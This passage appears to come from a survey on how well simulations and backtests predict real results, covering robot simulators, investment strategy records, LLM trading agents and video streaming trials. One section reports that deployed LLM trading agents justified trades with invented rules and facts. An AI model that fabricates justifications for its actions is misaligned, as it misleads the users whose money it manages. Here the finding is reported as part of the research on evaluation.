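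Some robot simulators misestimate how often policies succeed but still rank them roughly correctly. *DREAM* (2026) compared three policies on two tasks, both on a robot and in a simulated reconstruction of its workspace. Simulated success rates were 7 to 14 points too low in all but one case, but the simulator ranked the policies correctly on both tasks. This is modest evidence, since a random ranking of three policies is correct one time in six. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) describes a learned simulator whose scores are slightly too high but broadly preserve the policies' relative performance.

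Rankings are not always this reliable. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five policies that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Three established simulators had average rank correlations with reality of 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70. Briefly training the policies on data from the best simulator before testing them there raised its correlation to 0.88, but according to the paper, too much of this training can hide a policy's weaknesses. Each policy had only five real trials per condition, so the real rankings were also uncertain.

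A high correlation can also come from differences between tasks. *WoVR+* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 for a learned simulator, calculated from two policies on each of three tasks. Suppose the real success rates were 90% and 85% on an easy task, 50% and 45% on a medium one, and 10% and 5% on a hard one. A simulator that swapped the two policies' scores on every task would still have a correlation of 0.99 with the real results. *RoboWorld* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the overall scores of eight policies with a real-robot leaderboard, and finds a rank correlation of 0.97.

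*WoVR+* and *RoboWorld* measured these correlations on existing policies, before any optimiser had searched the simulator for high scores. Kieto's and Singh's policies failed after such a search. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) therefore recommends checking whether a learned simulator resists exploitation during training, as well as whether it ranks policies correctly.

Training in an imperfect simulator can still help. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) reports that policies trained in seven learned simulators improved in every configuration tested, although they did worse than policies trained in the conventional reference simulator. On a real robot, average progress through a bottle-lifting task rose from 10% to 25% with one learned simulator and to 30% with another.

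*WorldFailBench* (2026) found that learned simulators whose success rates tracked the reference well could still be wrong about which failures occurred and when. A developer who used such a simulator to decide what to fix could therefore work on the wrong problem.

A simulator can rank design choices correctly while producing policies that do not work. In *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023) compared five vision networks as components of robot policies. They trained one set of policies on real demonstrations for real robots, and another on simulated demonstrations for simulated robots. Results on a standard simulated benchmark correlated at −0.475 with the real results. In simulations set up to match the real tasks, the correlation was 0.895, and the network that did best in reality also came first or tied for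 first in simulation on all four tasks.

The team then ran the simulation-trained policies on the real robots. A robot arm's success at reaching a target fell from 97% to zero with three of the five vision networks, and its success at picking up a bottle fell from between 70% and 87% to zero with all five. Navigation policies, trained by trial and error in 800 scanned scenes, transferred much better. The best one succeeded on nine of ten real trips, compared with 60% in simulation. For the arm, the matched simulation could help a developer choose a vision network, but the policy itself had to learn from real demonstrations.

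## Records of investment strategies before and after launch

Nobody can replay a market with real money, so researchers compare a strategy's backtest with its record after some dividing date, such as the day a bank started selling it. In most of these studies, the later returns also come from applying fixed rules to market prices, often without trading costs. Costs missing from both periods cancel out, so the difference in returns mainly reflects luck in the backtest and later changes in the market. It also reflects any errors in which the backtest used data that wasn't yet available, since these can't occur after the dividing date.

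### Algorithms on Quantopian

*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) covers 888 trading algorithms that users wrote and backtested on the website Quantopian. Each had at least six months of later results, but Quantopian simulated those too, so the study provides little evidence about trade execution.

The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variance in later performance, a correlation below 0.16. The relationship was weak partly because six months of later returns give only a rough estimate of a Sharpe ratio, so even a perfect backtest would have left much of the variance unexplained. A machine-learning model that combined many features of each backtest did better, explaining 17% of the variance among algorithms it had not seen. Volatility, the largest fall from a peak and the use of hedging were better predictors than the Sharpe ratio.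 However, the algorithms' later periods probably overlapped, so some of these features may have predicted performance only because they suited the market at the time.

Quantopian could also count the backtests run on each algorithm, which outsiders can rarely do. The more backtests an author had run, the further the algorithm's later results fell short of its backtest. This is expected when authors choose the best of many trials, but they may also run more backtests on complicated algorithms that fail for other reasons.

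The winner of Quantopian's first contest described on the site's forum how they had picked shares by searching the web for lists such as the best performers of 2013, a year within the backtest period. The algorithm did very well during the one-month contest, then performed badly as the market declined. One month of new data was not enough to show that the strategy had relied on hindsight and a rising market.

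### Strategies sold by investment banks

Investment banks sell rule-based strategies designed to profit from well-known patterns, such as the tendency of cheap shares to outperform (value) or of recent winners to keep rising (momentum). Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez (2017) compared the backtests and live records of 215 such strategies from 15 banks. According to LeCompte's summary, *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, the backtests covered 10.7 years on average and the live records 4.6 years. The median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live, and the median decline was 73%. Only 18 of the 215 strategies did at least as well live as in the backtest, and 65 had a negative live Sharpe ratio.

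The financial crisis of 2008–2009 might explain some of the fall, so the researchers also compared only the last three years before launch with the first three years after it. Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) reports that the median loss was still 62%. This comparison does not fully exclude the effect of the crisis, because banks launched 96 of the strategies between 2005 and 2009, and the three years before or after most of those launches include part of the crisis.

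The most complex strategies lost over 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest ones, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018). Overfitting would produce this pattern, because a strategy with more rules and settings has more versions to try.

Live records can have survivorship bias too. LeCompte's *Alternative Beta Live* summarises a 2019 follow-up by Suhonen and Lennkh, which covered 349 strategies. Banks discontinued about 22% of these between 2008 and 2017, and dropped the most complex at twice the rate of simpler ones. Performance data that omit the discontinued strategies overstate returns, by up to 37% for strategies that trade only shares. A study that uses such data would therefore understate the loss after launch.

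The most recent and largest study, Liu's *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026), examined 1,726 strategies from ten institutions over 2009–2025, using data from the asset manager that employs Liu. To make the strategies comparable, Liu rescaled their returns to a volatility of 10% a year. The average return was 4.1% in the last 12 months before launch and 1.0% in the first 12 months after it, so the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.41 to 0.10. The returns before and after launch both exclude trading costs. The sample leaves out strategies that the institutions designed but never launched.

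Backtests were a poor guide to which strategies would do best. An extra percentage point of return in the year before launch predicted only about 0.14 points more in the year after. When Liu measured live returns relative to similar strategies, the figure was 0.03. Liu concludes that backtests mostly reflect how well a type of strategy was doing before launch, not the merits of the particular strategy. But Liu rescaled live returns for volatility only for the first figure, so part of the difference between the two may come from the scaling.

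### Smart beta indexes

An ordinary share index gives the largest companies the most weight. A *smart beta* index follows some other rule meant to beat the market, and fund companies sell exchange-traded funds (ETFs) that track it. Huang, Song and Xiang (2024), in *The Smart Beta Mirage*, collected the returns of 223 indexes tracked by US funds that listed between 2000 and 2018. They split each index's record at the date its fund listed, when investors could first buy the fund.

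After adjustment for how strongly they moved with the market, the indexes on average beat it by 2.77% a year in the 13 years before listing and trailed it by 0.44% a year in the six years after. With an S&P 500 fund as the benchmark, they went from 3.07% above to 0.87% below.

These figures are for the indexes, which pay no trading costs. Huang and colleagues found that the funds' own returns after listing trailed the market by 0.59% a year before fees and 0.87% after them. Running a real fund therefore cost investors about 0.4 percentage points a year, while the index's own performance fell by 3.2 points, so most of the loss would have occurred even if trading were free.

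The fall is much smaller close to the listing date. In the year before listing, the indexes were 1.21% above the market, compared with 0.69% in the year after, a difference that chance could easily explain. With three years on each side, the figure fell from 1.51% to 0.15%, a statistically significant difference.

Li and West (2017), in *Live from Newport Beach. It's Smart Beta!*, found a somewhat smaller drop in performance. They split the record of each of 125 indexes at the launch date of the index rather than the fund, and measured returns above the S&P 500 without adjusting for market exposure. The average index beat the S&P 500 by 2.8% a year in the backtest and by 0.5% a year live. Li and West work for a company that designs smart beta indexes.

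### Predictors published in academic journals

Academic studies have a useful extra date, because years can pass between the end of a study's data and its publication. McLean and Pontiff, in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), used this interval to separate luck from the effect of publication. They rebuilt 97 anomalies, or predictors of share returns, from 80 studies and compared each one's simulated returns in three periods:

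- the original study's data, which covered 27 years on average
- the gap between the end of the data and publication, which averaged almost five years
- the years after publication, which averaged 13.

In McLean and Pontiff's study of published stock-return predictors, the average return was 0.58% a month in the original data. It was 26% lower between the end of that data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. If the original returns had been pure luck, they would have vanished in new data. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that overfitting could explain, since some traders probably read early drafts and began to compete the returns away. The further 32-point drop is then a minimum estimate of the effect of publication, provided nothing else changed when the papers appeared.

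Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, found that the Sharpe ratio fell by 43% after publication. They had dropped 12 of their 72 predictors because their Sharpe ratios were below 0.3 in the original data. Quantpedia's *In-Sample vs. Out-Of-Sample Analysis of Trading Strategies* covers 355 strategies from research papers, including some that trade bonds, commodities and cryptocurrencies. The median Sharpe ratio was 1.18 up to the end of each paper's data and 0.66 afterwards, a fall of 44%. Quantpedia included only strategies it still maintained, which may have favoured strategies that survived.

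### How much of the edge disappeared

| Strategies | Measure of the edge | Dividing date | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 215 bank strategies | Median Sharpe ratio | Launch | 73% |
| 1,726 bank and asset-manager strategies | Average return at 10% volatility, one year each side | Launch | 76% |
| 125 smart beta indexes | Average return above the S&P 500 | Index launch | 82% |
| 223 smart beta indexes | Average market-adjusted return | Fund listing | 116% |
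| 97 published predictors | Average monthly return | End of original data, until publication | 26% |
| 97 published predictors | Average monthly return | Publication | 58% |
| 60 published predictors | Sharpe ratio | Publication | 43% |
| 355 strategies from research papers | Median Sharpe ratio | End of original data | 44% |

Products for sale lost more of their performance than academic predictors did. Sellers may overfit more because a good backtest attracts customers, but the measures also differ. A Sharpe ratio compares a strategy with cash, while the smart beta studies compare it with the share market, which is much harder to beat. The index that lost 116% of its edge over the market went from beating the market to slightly trailing it, so its investors still earned close to the market's return.

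The measured loss also depends on the periods compared. Liu used the final year before launch as the baseline, whereas Suhonen and his co-authors used the whole backtest. Within one study, the loss fell from 73% to 62% when the researchers shortened the periods.

The Quantopian study doesn't fit in the table because its main result is about how well backtests predicted later performance, not how far average performance fell.

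### Launching after a good run

If banks launch more strategies of a type that has just had a few unusually good years, returns would fall back to normal after launch even if the designers had not overfitted anything.

Liu sorted strategies into five equal groups, according to how far the returns of similar strategies in the year before launch exceeded their long-run average. After launch, performance improved by about 0.8 percentage points in the lowest group and fell by roughly 3.5 to 4.5 points in the top two. Some of this pattern is arithmetic, because a good year for similar strategies usually raises a strategy's own return before launch, which leaves it further to fall whether or not anyone timed the launch. Liu found no sign that institutions launched strategies at their individual peaks.

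Launch timing explains less of the fall in smart beta indexes' performance after listing. Huang and colleagues compared each index with the oldest index of the same type, for example a new value index with the Russell 1000 Value Index. A good run for value shares would help both indexes, so it would not give the newer one an advantage. The newer indexes beat the older ones by 2.74% a year before listing and trailed them by 0.93% afterwards.

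The evidence for the timing explanation is mixed. Li and West found that performance relative to the market peaked about six months before the index launch, as the explanation predicts. Huang and colleagues found that indexes had done better over the whole backtest than in the year or two before the fund listed, which is the opposite of what it predicts.

A long-term decline in the returns to well-known patterns could also make later periods look worse. Huang and colleagues dismiss this partly because an earlier study put the decline at only 0.3 percentage points a year, while they found a fall of 3.2 points. That comparison is misleading because the midpoints of their two periods are about nine and a half years apart, so a decline of 0.3 points a year would add up to almost 3 points. The comparison with older indexes is better evidence, because a decline in the whole type would affect old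 and new indexes alike.

### Overfitting or crowding

*Crowding* is the loss of profit that occurs when many traders adopt the same strategy. It counts as change, whereas overfitting is chance.

Returns on academic predictors decline slowly, which is the best evidence against overfitting as the main cause. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) reports that average returns are about 25% lower over the first three years after the original data end, 40% lower by year five and 50% lower by year ten. Returns that came from luck should disappear within months. The paper therefore treats the 25% fall as an upper limit on the effect of selecting lucky results, and estimates that luck explains only about half of it. By that estimate, most of the eventual 50% fall was a real decline in what the predictors could earn. McLean and Pontiff found no decline in the first year of new data, although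 one year of returns is noisy.

McLean and Pontiff also found signs that traders were reacting to publication. Trading volume rose in the shares that the predictors selected, and short selling became more concentrated in those marked as overpriced. Returns after publication were lower for predictors based on shares that are cheap and safe to trade, which competitors can act on most easily. A general decline over time does not explain the results, because predictors still lost 53% of their return after publication when McLean and Pontiff compared them with other predictors in the same month.

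Falck and colleagues reached a different conclusion by examining which predictors lost the most. The year of publication explained 30% of the differences in loss, with newer predictors losing more. Measures of overfitting explained another 15%. These included the number of operations needed to calculate the predictor, and how much removing a random tenth of the shares or the most influential 0.1% of observations changed its Sharpe ratio. Measures of how easily competitors could trade on the predictor added almost nothing.

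This result does not rule out crowding. Newer predictors may have lost more because researchers had tried more ideas by then, or because traders now copy published ideas faster, and the year of publication is not enough to tell these explanations apart. The analysis also explains only why some predictors lost more than others, so it would miss any crowding that affected all of them equally.

Publication may not be what weakened the published strategies, because strategies that no researcher had proposed weakened about as much. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) describes 29,000 strategies that a computer built from 240 accounting variables, mostly as simple ratios and changes. The researchers kept those whose average return was more than two standard errors from zero during the period in which a matching published predictor was first tested. Afterwards, both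 the computer-built strategies and the published predictors earned about half of their original returns. But traders could have discovered similar strategies themselves, or the two groups may hold many of the same shares, so that trading on one would also affect the other.

For products sold to investors, the evidence for overfitting is stronger. Huang and colleagues found no sign that the largest smart beta funds suffered most from crowding. Performance fell further for indexes tracked by smaller funds, by 4.2 percentage points a year compared with 2.3 for those tracked by larger funds. The overall fall was almost as large, at 3.0 points, when the researchers used only data from after the academic work behind each index was published. Liu found that strategies launched in years with many launches did not lose more on average than others, although the number of launches is only a rough measure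 of how much money follows a strategy.

Performance fell more where designers had more freedom. It fell by 1.8 points a year for value and growth indexes, which rely on the most familiar patterns. Indexes that combined several patterns had the best backtests and the largest falls. The fall was also larger when the fund company had more control over the index design, and smaller when several funds tracked the index or when it could include only shares from an existing index.

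A large index provider released a value index in 1997 that did no better than the market for years. In December 2014 it released an "enhanced" version that had beaten the market in its backtest. A fund tracking the new version listed soon afterwards, and the enhanced index then trailed the market.

Fund companies have a reason to produce strong backtests. Huang and colleagues found that funds with backtests one standard deviation better than average took in an extra 6% of their assets a month in their first year, compared with a median inflow of 11% a month.

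### Do published factors replicate?

*Factors* are patterns in returns that many shares have in common, such as value and momentum. In *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (2023), Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Pedersen argue that most published factors are real. According to Quantpedia's summary, more than 80% of US factors remained statistically significant when rebuilt with consistent and more practical methods. Results were similar for 153 factors across 93 countries. Researchers found most of these factors in US data, and a pattern that was only luck there would have no reason to appear elsewhere.

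The success of the computer-built strategies supports this view. Choosing the best of thousands of backtests should select many lucky ones, yet the chosen group kept about half of its returns, so many of the strategies must have captured something that persisted.

However, a factor counts as significant if its return is distinguishable from zero, even if it is much lower than in the original study. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen's result is therefore compatible with the 43% to 58% declines in returns after publication. For someone deciding whether to trade a factor, the size of the remaining return matters more than whether it is above zero.

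Falck and colleagues found that Sharpe ratios were about 90% lower in foreign markets than in the original US data, but foreign markets contain fewer shares, so portfolios there are less diversified. If the random part of each share's return is independent of the others, the Sharpe ratio grows with the square root of the number of shares, so an equally good predictor has half the Sharpe ratio in a market with a quarter as many shares. After adjusting for the number of shares, Falck and colleagues put the reduction at 25% to 50%.

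Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller tested 231 predictors in 39 countries. According to Quantpedia, they found a reliable fall in returns after publication only in the United States. If traders everywhere had copied the published research, returns should have fallen in other countries too. Crowding could still explain the result if most of those traders concentrated on US shares. Overfitting could also explain it, because researchers had fitted most of the predictors to US data, so chance would have inflated the US returns before publication but not the foreign ones.

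Most of these replications also leave out trading costs, so a factor can replicate and still earn a trader almost nothing, as Chen and Velikov's estimate for the average anomaly suggests.

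## AI traders run in backtest, on paper and with real money

Rerunning a strategy's backtest over the months after launch helps separate changes in the market from differences in execution. *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* does this for AI methods that trade cryptocurrency. The researchers backtested 32 methods on 2025, moved 14 of them to paper trading and four to live trading, and reran the backtest over the new months.

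### From 32 methods to four

Twenty-four of the methods use machine learning to predict the returns of ten large cryptocurrencies from past prices and trading volumes. They buy the coins with the highest predictions and never sell short. Two more learned by trial and error to trade a single coin, ether. Three use a language model to interpret prices or news. The last three are *agents*, which add components to a language model, such as a memory of past trades or a team of simulated analysts.

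The researchers used data from 2021 to 2023 for training and data from 2024 to choose each method's settings, such as position limits and leverage (the size of a position relative to the money behind it). They then ran the backtest on 2025 data, including trading fees. Bitcoin lost 7.63% that year. In the backtest, 23 of the 24 machine-learning methods made money, while all eight methods that didn't use machine learning lost money.

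Paper trading ran from 4 June to 21 September 2026 in simulated accounts at the cryptocurrency exchange OKX. The researchers wanted every type of method in this stage, so they included eight machine-learning methods and six others, even though all six had lost money in 2025. They did not choose strictly by rank. TradingAgents, which lost the least in 2025 of the methods outside machine learning, is missing from the paper-trading results.

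On paper, the two groups almost swapped places. The median return of the eight machine-learning methods went from 36.0% in the 2025 backtest to −9.8%, and only two of them made money. The median of the other six went from −29.9% to 13.2%, and all six made money. (The individual returns in the paper give a 2025 median of −30.9%, not −29.9%.)

These figures are hard to compare. The backtest covers a year and the paper trading only three and a half months. The settings for two language models, DeepSeek and Qwen, also differed between the two stages, according to the paper's appendix, although the paper describes each method's settings as fixed. In the 2025 backtest they traded only Bitcoin with tenfold leverage, so a price move of about 10% in the wrong direction could wipe out the money behind their positions. In paper trading they used twofold leverage, and no coin could exceed 15% of the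 account. Their 2025 losses of 43% and 69% are therefore weak evidence about the versions used in paper trading.

The market helped too. Bitcoin gained 30.35% during the paper-trading months, and only three of the 14 methods beat it.

### The same months in a backtest and on paper

| | Backtest of 2025 | Backtest of June–September 2026 | Paper trading, June–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of eight machine-learning methods | 36.0% | −17.4% | −9.8% |
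| Median of six other methods | −30.9% | 9.4% | 13.2% |
| GATs (machine learning) | 71.70% | −15.88% | −8.79% |
| Qwen (language model) | −68.62% | 11.35% | 37.77% |

GATs, a neural network that models how the coins relate to one another, had the highest return in the 2025 backtest. The first two columns show GATs in the same simulator on different data, so its fall of almost 88 percentage points between them comes from luck in 2025 and changes in the market. The last two columns cover the same months and differ only in execution. GATs returned 7 percentage points more on paper than in the matching backtest.

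Across all 14 methods, the rank correlation with paper trading, calculated from the published returns, is 0.96 for the matching backtest and −0.48 for the 2025 backtest. The simulator ranked the methods almost correctly, but only on data that did not exist when the researchers had to choose a method.

It is harder to tell how much of the first step was due to luck and how much to change. The researchers picked most of the eight machine-learning methods for their high 2025 returns, which favours methods that got lucky. But nearly all 24 made money that year, including those they didn't pick, so this selection cannot be the whole explanation. The methods also share inputs and the same ten coins, so a single favourable year could have raised all their returns.

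Execution did not systematically reduce returns. Ten of the 14 methods earned more on paper than in the matching backtest, and the average gap in either direction was 6.25 points. The backtest already charged fees, and paper trading left out some of the costs that usually reduce a strategy's returns, because simulated orders do not move the real market.

The delay between decision and trade also had almost no correlation (0.05) with the size of the gap. It averaged 19 seconds for the machine-learning methods, 187 seconds for the language models and 523 seconds for the agents, but prices can move either way during the delay. Qwen had the largest gap, 26 points, although its trades came closest to their intended prices. A more likely cause is that Qwen made different decisions in the two tests, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

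### Four weeks of real money

The researchers chose the methods with the highest *alpha* on 23 August for live trading, which ran from 24 August to 21 September. Alpha is the return that a method's exposure to Bitcoin doesn't explain. One passage of the paper mentions five methods, but the results cover four.

| Method | Backtest | Paper | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (machine learning) | −2.25% | −0.48% | −0.33% |
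| TRA (machine learning) | −9.21% | −10.82% | −14.74% |
| XGBoost (machine learning) | −3.60% | 0.34% | −0.79% |
| Qwen (language model) | 6.18% | 10.10% | 3.72% |
| Bitcoin, bought and held | 11.63% | 11.63% | 11.63% |

None of the four matched Bitcoin, and three lost money. However, four weeks is too short to show that they lack skill. Qwen's live returns had an annualised volatility of 32%, or about 9 percentage points over four weeks, which is more than the 8 points by which it trailed Bitcoin. The choice of methods was also sensitive to timing. TRA was among the top four on 23 August, but by 21 September its alpha over the whole paper-trading period ranked ninth of 14.

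Paper trading predicted live returns only slightly better than the backtest did. Its returns differed from live returns by an average of 2.9 points, compared with 3.2 for the backtest, and Qwen's backtest return was closer to its live return than its paper return was. The improvement was much larger for the Sharpe ratio, where paper trading's average error was about half the backtest's.

Live trades missed their intended prices by about six times as much as paper trades using the same methods. The average live difference is 1.86% in the paper's text, but the table gives the figures in thousandths, which would make it 0.186%. The smaller figure is more plausible because the coins were heavily traded and the average delay was 47 seconds. Even 0.186% is almost twice the exchange's 0.10% fee, although some of the differences may have been in the trader's favour.

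### What a language model remembers

A language model's training data may cover the period of a backtest, a problem that ordinary trading rules do not have. A model that finished training in 2025 may have learned from thousands of articles about the markets of 2022. In a backtest on 2022, it can trade on that information, even if the program gives it only data from before each decision. This is a form of *leakage*, in which information from the future reaches the policy. Paper and live trading avoid it because the training data cannot include articles about days that have not happened yet.

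*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) measured this memory by asking GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any market data, how individual US stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, and it got the direction right 75% of the time, against 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after its training ended, the correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.55.

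Leakage can also come from the data the backtest supplies. Many backtests match news to prices by date, so a headline published at 4:05 p.m. appears beside that day's 4:00 p.m. closing price. Wang tested a simple rule that buys after good company news and sells short after bad news. The rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade when news was matched by date, but lost 6.7 basis points per trade when it could trade only at the next market opening after publication. Most of the apparent profit came from 178 headlines published after the close.

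To catch such errors, Wang's program replays the model's recorded answers in a copy of the market where everything after a chosen day is random. If anything in the prompts up to that day changes, future information has leaked in. When the chosen days were ones on which the agent traded, the check caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted. With fixed days, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data. It cannot detect what the model remembers from training.

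One way to keep a model from relying on memory is to hide what it is trading. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of 300 large Chinese stocks with codes and the dates with day numbers, but kept the real price movements. They first tested whether ten language models could see through the disguise. The best model identified the right stock on its first guess only 3% of the time.

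The disguise changed how the models traded. With the real stock code visible, one model increased its holding of a "defensive blue-chip". The program had supplied only prices and volumes, so that description must have come from memory. With the code hidden and the same numbers, the model did not trade in any of the 25 tests.

Hiding the companies' identities hardly changed returns, though. In a fuller version of the test, where one model could look up market data before trading, its median return over ten short periods was −2.11% with identities visible and −1.83% with them hidden. A model can remember a company's reputation without remembering how its price moved next. Hiding identities also removes information that a real investor would legitimately have, such as what a company sells, so a poor result does not prove that the model would trade badly with names visible.

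Even without leakage, a high return may not reflect skill. Zhu and colleagues ran ten models on disguised stocks from January 2024 to April 2026. Klement (2026) reports in *AI cannot pick stocks* that five of them beat the index, and that the best returned 85.3% against the index's 36.9%. After the researchers removed the returns due to the overall market and to investment styles, one model had an alpha of 0.2% from picking stocks and the other nine had negative alphas. Wang found the same pattern in US stocks, where none of 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and market and style exposure explained 78% of the return in the median run.

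### A replay that beat its own account

A backtest can also misrepresent what the trading system did. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares a broker's record of a paper account with a later simulation of the same strategy. The system buys about ten of the US stocks that have recently risen the most, and language models can adjust the weights and the cash reserve. During the recorded period, however, the account used fixed fallback rules instead of the models, so its results don't measure the models' skill.

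Between March and August 2026 the account gained 34.5%, compared with 14.4% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, but the account also fell much further from its peak. The simulation returned 25.8 percentage points more than the account over the dates they shared. One reason was that the account made no trades in 17 sessions in March and April, because only a program that wrote reports was running. The account also kept small leftover holdings that the simulation lacked. Most backtests assume that the software runs every day and completes every sale.

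Despite that gap, the two sets of daily returns had a correlation of 0.985. That figure covers only the 98 trading days after the interruption, and a steady gap does not lower a correlation. If a simulation earned exactly 0.1 points more than the account every day, the two would be perfectly correlated, but the simulation would be worth about 10% more after 98 days. When Jia and colleagues started a new simulation from the account's actual holdings on 11 August, it differed from the account by only 0.6 points, though over a much shorter period.

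The simulation also had timing errors. The team found and fixed a bug that assigned future values of a volatility index to earlier dates. Some early decisions also used prices from later in the day than the simulated trade. The team delayed every decision by one session to remove that advantage. Simulated returns rose instead of falling, as they did with late orders in one of the TradeArena tests.

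### Thousands of agents in use

These experiments involve a handful of accounts, while *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers thousands. In the first of its two groups, users funded 3,505 accounts with real ether. For 21 days in February and March 2026, copies of one language model traded 12 newly created joke currencies on the users' behalf.

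The median account ended with 49.2% of its starting value, and 16.2% made a profit. Users still withdrew 92% of all the ether they had deposited, which suggests that larger accounts did better or that much of the money was never traded. Fees took 2.3% of each trade, so an agent that moved its whole balance in and out of a coin 15 times would have lost half of it to fees alone. The agents also tended to act together, and 1,544 of them bought the same coin within one hour.

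*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers tested the agents extensively before launch. In testing, agents justified 57% of sales with trading rules that did not exist, and rewriting the instructions cut this to 3%. With real money, agents invented facts or rules in 13.3% of trades at first and 6.1% three weeks later. The two measures differ, since the first counts only sales, but the problem was clearly further from solved than the tests had suggested.

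The second group traded cryptocurrency futures from June to August 2026. It included 500 to 599 agents over the whole period, mostly with paper accounts of $10,000. Between 8 June and 26 July the group lost $217,000, and it would have lost $148,000 even without fees. The paper accounts filled orders with no slippage, left out the periodic payments that futures traders make to one another, and closed failing positions much later than the real exchange would have. Real accounts making the same decisions would probably have lost more.

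Human traders on the same exchange did better. Over four days in August, 41% of the agents' completed trades made money, compared with 50% for a sample of small traders. The sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may overrepresent successful traders. Luck also makes small comparisons unreliable. In one test, shifting an otherwise identical agent's schedule by 15 minutes turned an $88 loss into a $21 gain.

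### How studies report their backtests

Most published results for LLM traders come from backtests. Xu and colleagues checked whether 18 studies gave enough information to judge their results. They scored the studies on six questions, giving full marks on a question only if a study documented everything on their list. They left questions that didn't apply to a study out of its count.

| Question | Studies assessed | Full information | Partial | None |
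|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was each input available, and when did orders fill? | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Could the model remember the test period? | 16 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| How did the researchers choose the assets? | 14 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| What did trading cost? | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| How did they choose the settings, and did they repeat the runs? | 16 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Did they test separate market periods? | 14 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

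The last row is uncertain because, according to the review's text, only four studies gave full information on market periods. Missing information does not prove that a result is wrong. Xu and colleagues chose the studies to represent different designs, so the counts are not estimates for the whole field.

Some published tests choose stocks using information from the future. The trading system FinCon considered a stock only if it had more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined, so nobody could have known at the start of the test which stocks would qualify. Many tests are also short. Of ten studies that used real prices and gave complete dates, eight ran no continuous test of a year or more.

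*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) examined 80 systems that turn a language model's output into trades. It found that trading costs were stated for 47 of them and that 50 kept their training and test data in chronological order. An earlier audit had found a cost model in only one of 19 such systems, so either cost reporting has improved or the two counts use different standards.

LiveTradeBench, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues also reviewed, lets language models trade on prices and news as they arrive, so the models can't see future prices or news. However, the simulated trades incur no fees or spreads.

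## Trials with real users and real workloads outside finance

Online services can test several policies at once by assigning each visitor to one of them at random. Every policy then gets a similar mix of visitors, devices and times of day. Anything that changes during the trial affects all the policies equally, unlike in a before-and-after comparison. Any difference in results comes from the policies or from luck in the assignment, and luck matters less as the trial gets larger.

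### Five ways to stream television

A video service cuts each programme into chunks a few seconds long and stores several versions of each, from small and blurry to large and sharp. A controller chooses which version of the next chunk to send. If a chunk arrives too late, the viewer's *buffer* (the video already downloaded but not yet played) runs out and the picture freezes, or stalls.

In *Learning in situ* (2020), Yan, Ayers and colleagues compared five controllers on Puffer, a free website they built to stream live US television. Viewers did not know which controller they had. The main trial ran for about eight months in 2019 and covered 637,189 streams, or 13.1 years of viewing.

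| Controller | How it chooses | Time stalled | Picture quality (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBA | Simple rule: the fuller the buffer, the larger the chunk | 0.19% | 16.56 |
| Pensieve | Neural network trained by trial and error in simulation | 0.17% | 16.26 |
| MPC-HM | Plans several chunks ahead from recent speeds | 0.22% | 16.61 |
| RobustMPC-HM | A more cautious version of MPC-HM | 0.12% | 16.01 |
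| Fugu | Plans like MPC-HM, but predicts download times with a neural network trained on Puffer's own traffic | 0.13% | 16.64 |

In its developers' tests, Pensieve had beaten BBA and both MPC controllers. On Puffer it stalled about a tenth less than BBA, but the 95% intervals for stalling extended 13% to 21% either side of the estimates, so the difference could be due to chance. Its picture quality was clearly worse. This may be partly because Pensieve aims for a high *bitrate* (data per second of video), whereas the other four controllers received the measured picture quality of every version.

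A cleaner test of simulator training compared two copies of Fugu, one trained on real Puffer traffic and the other in an emulator. The emulator runs real video software over an artificial connection that replays recorded speeds. On Puffer, the emulator-trained copy did far worse than every other controller. The controllers' ranking in the emulator, where Pensieve stalled least and MPC-HM gave the best picture, was also wrong.

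The recorded speeds came from a US government survey of home broadband and differed markedly from the speeds on Puffer. Yan and colleagues therefore retrained Pensieve on speeds recorded on Puffer and ran another trial with 244,028 streams. The retrained version beat the original but was still significantly worse than BBA and Fugu, so unrepresentative data explains only part of Pensieve's poor result.

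Change over time does not seem to explain much either. Versions of Fugu trained up to 11 months earlier did about as well as one retrained every day.

A controller trained in simulation can still bring a small gain. In *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested a Pensieve-like scheme at Facebook. It raised the bitrate by 1.6%, according to Yan and colleagues' 2019 draft, but a sample of 30 million streams showed no detectable change in stalling.

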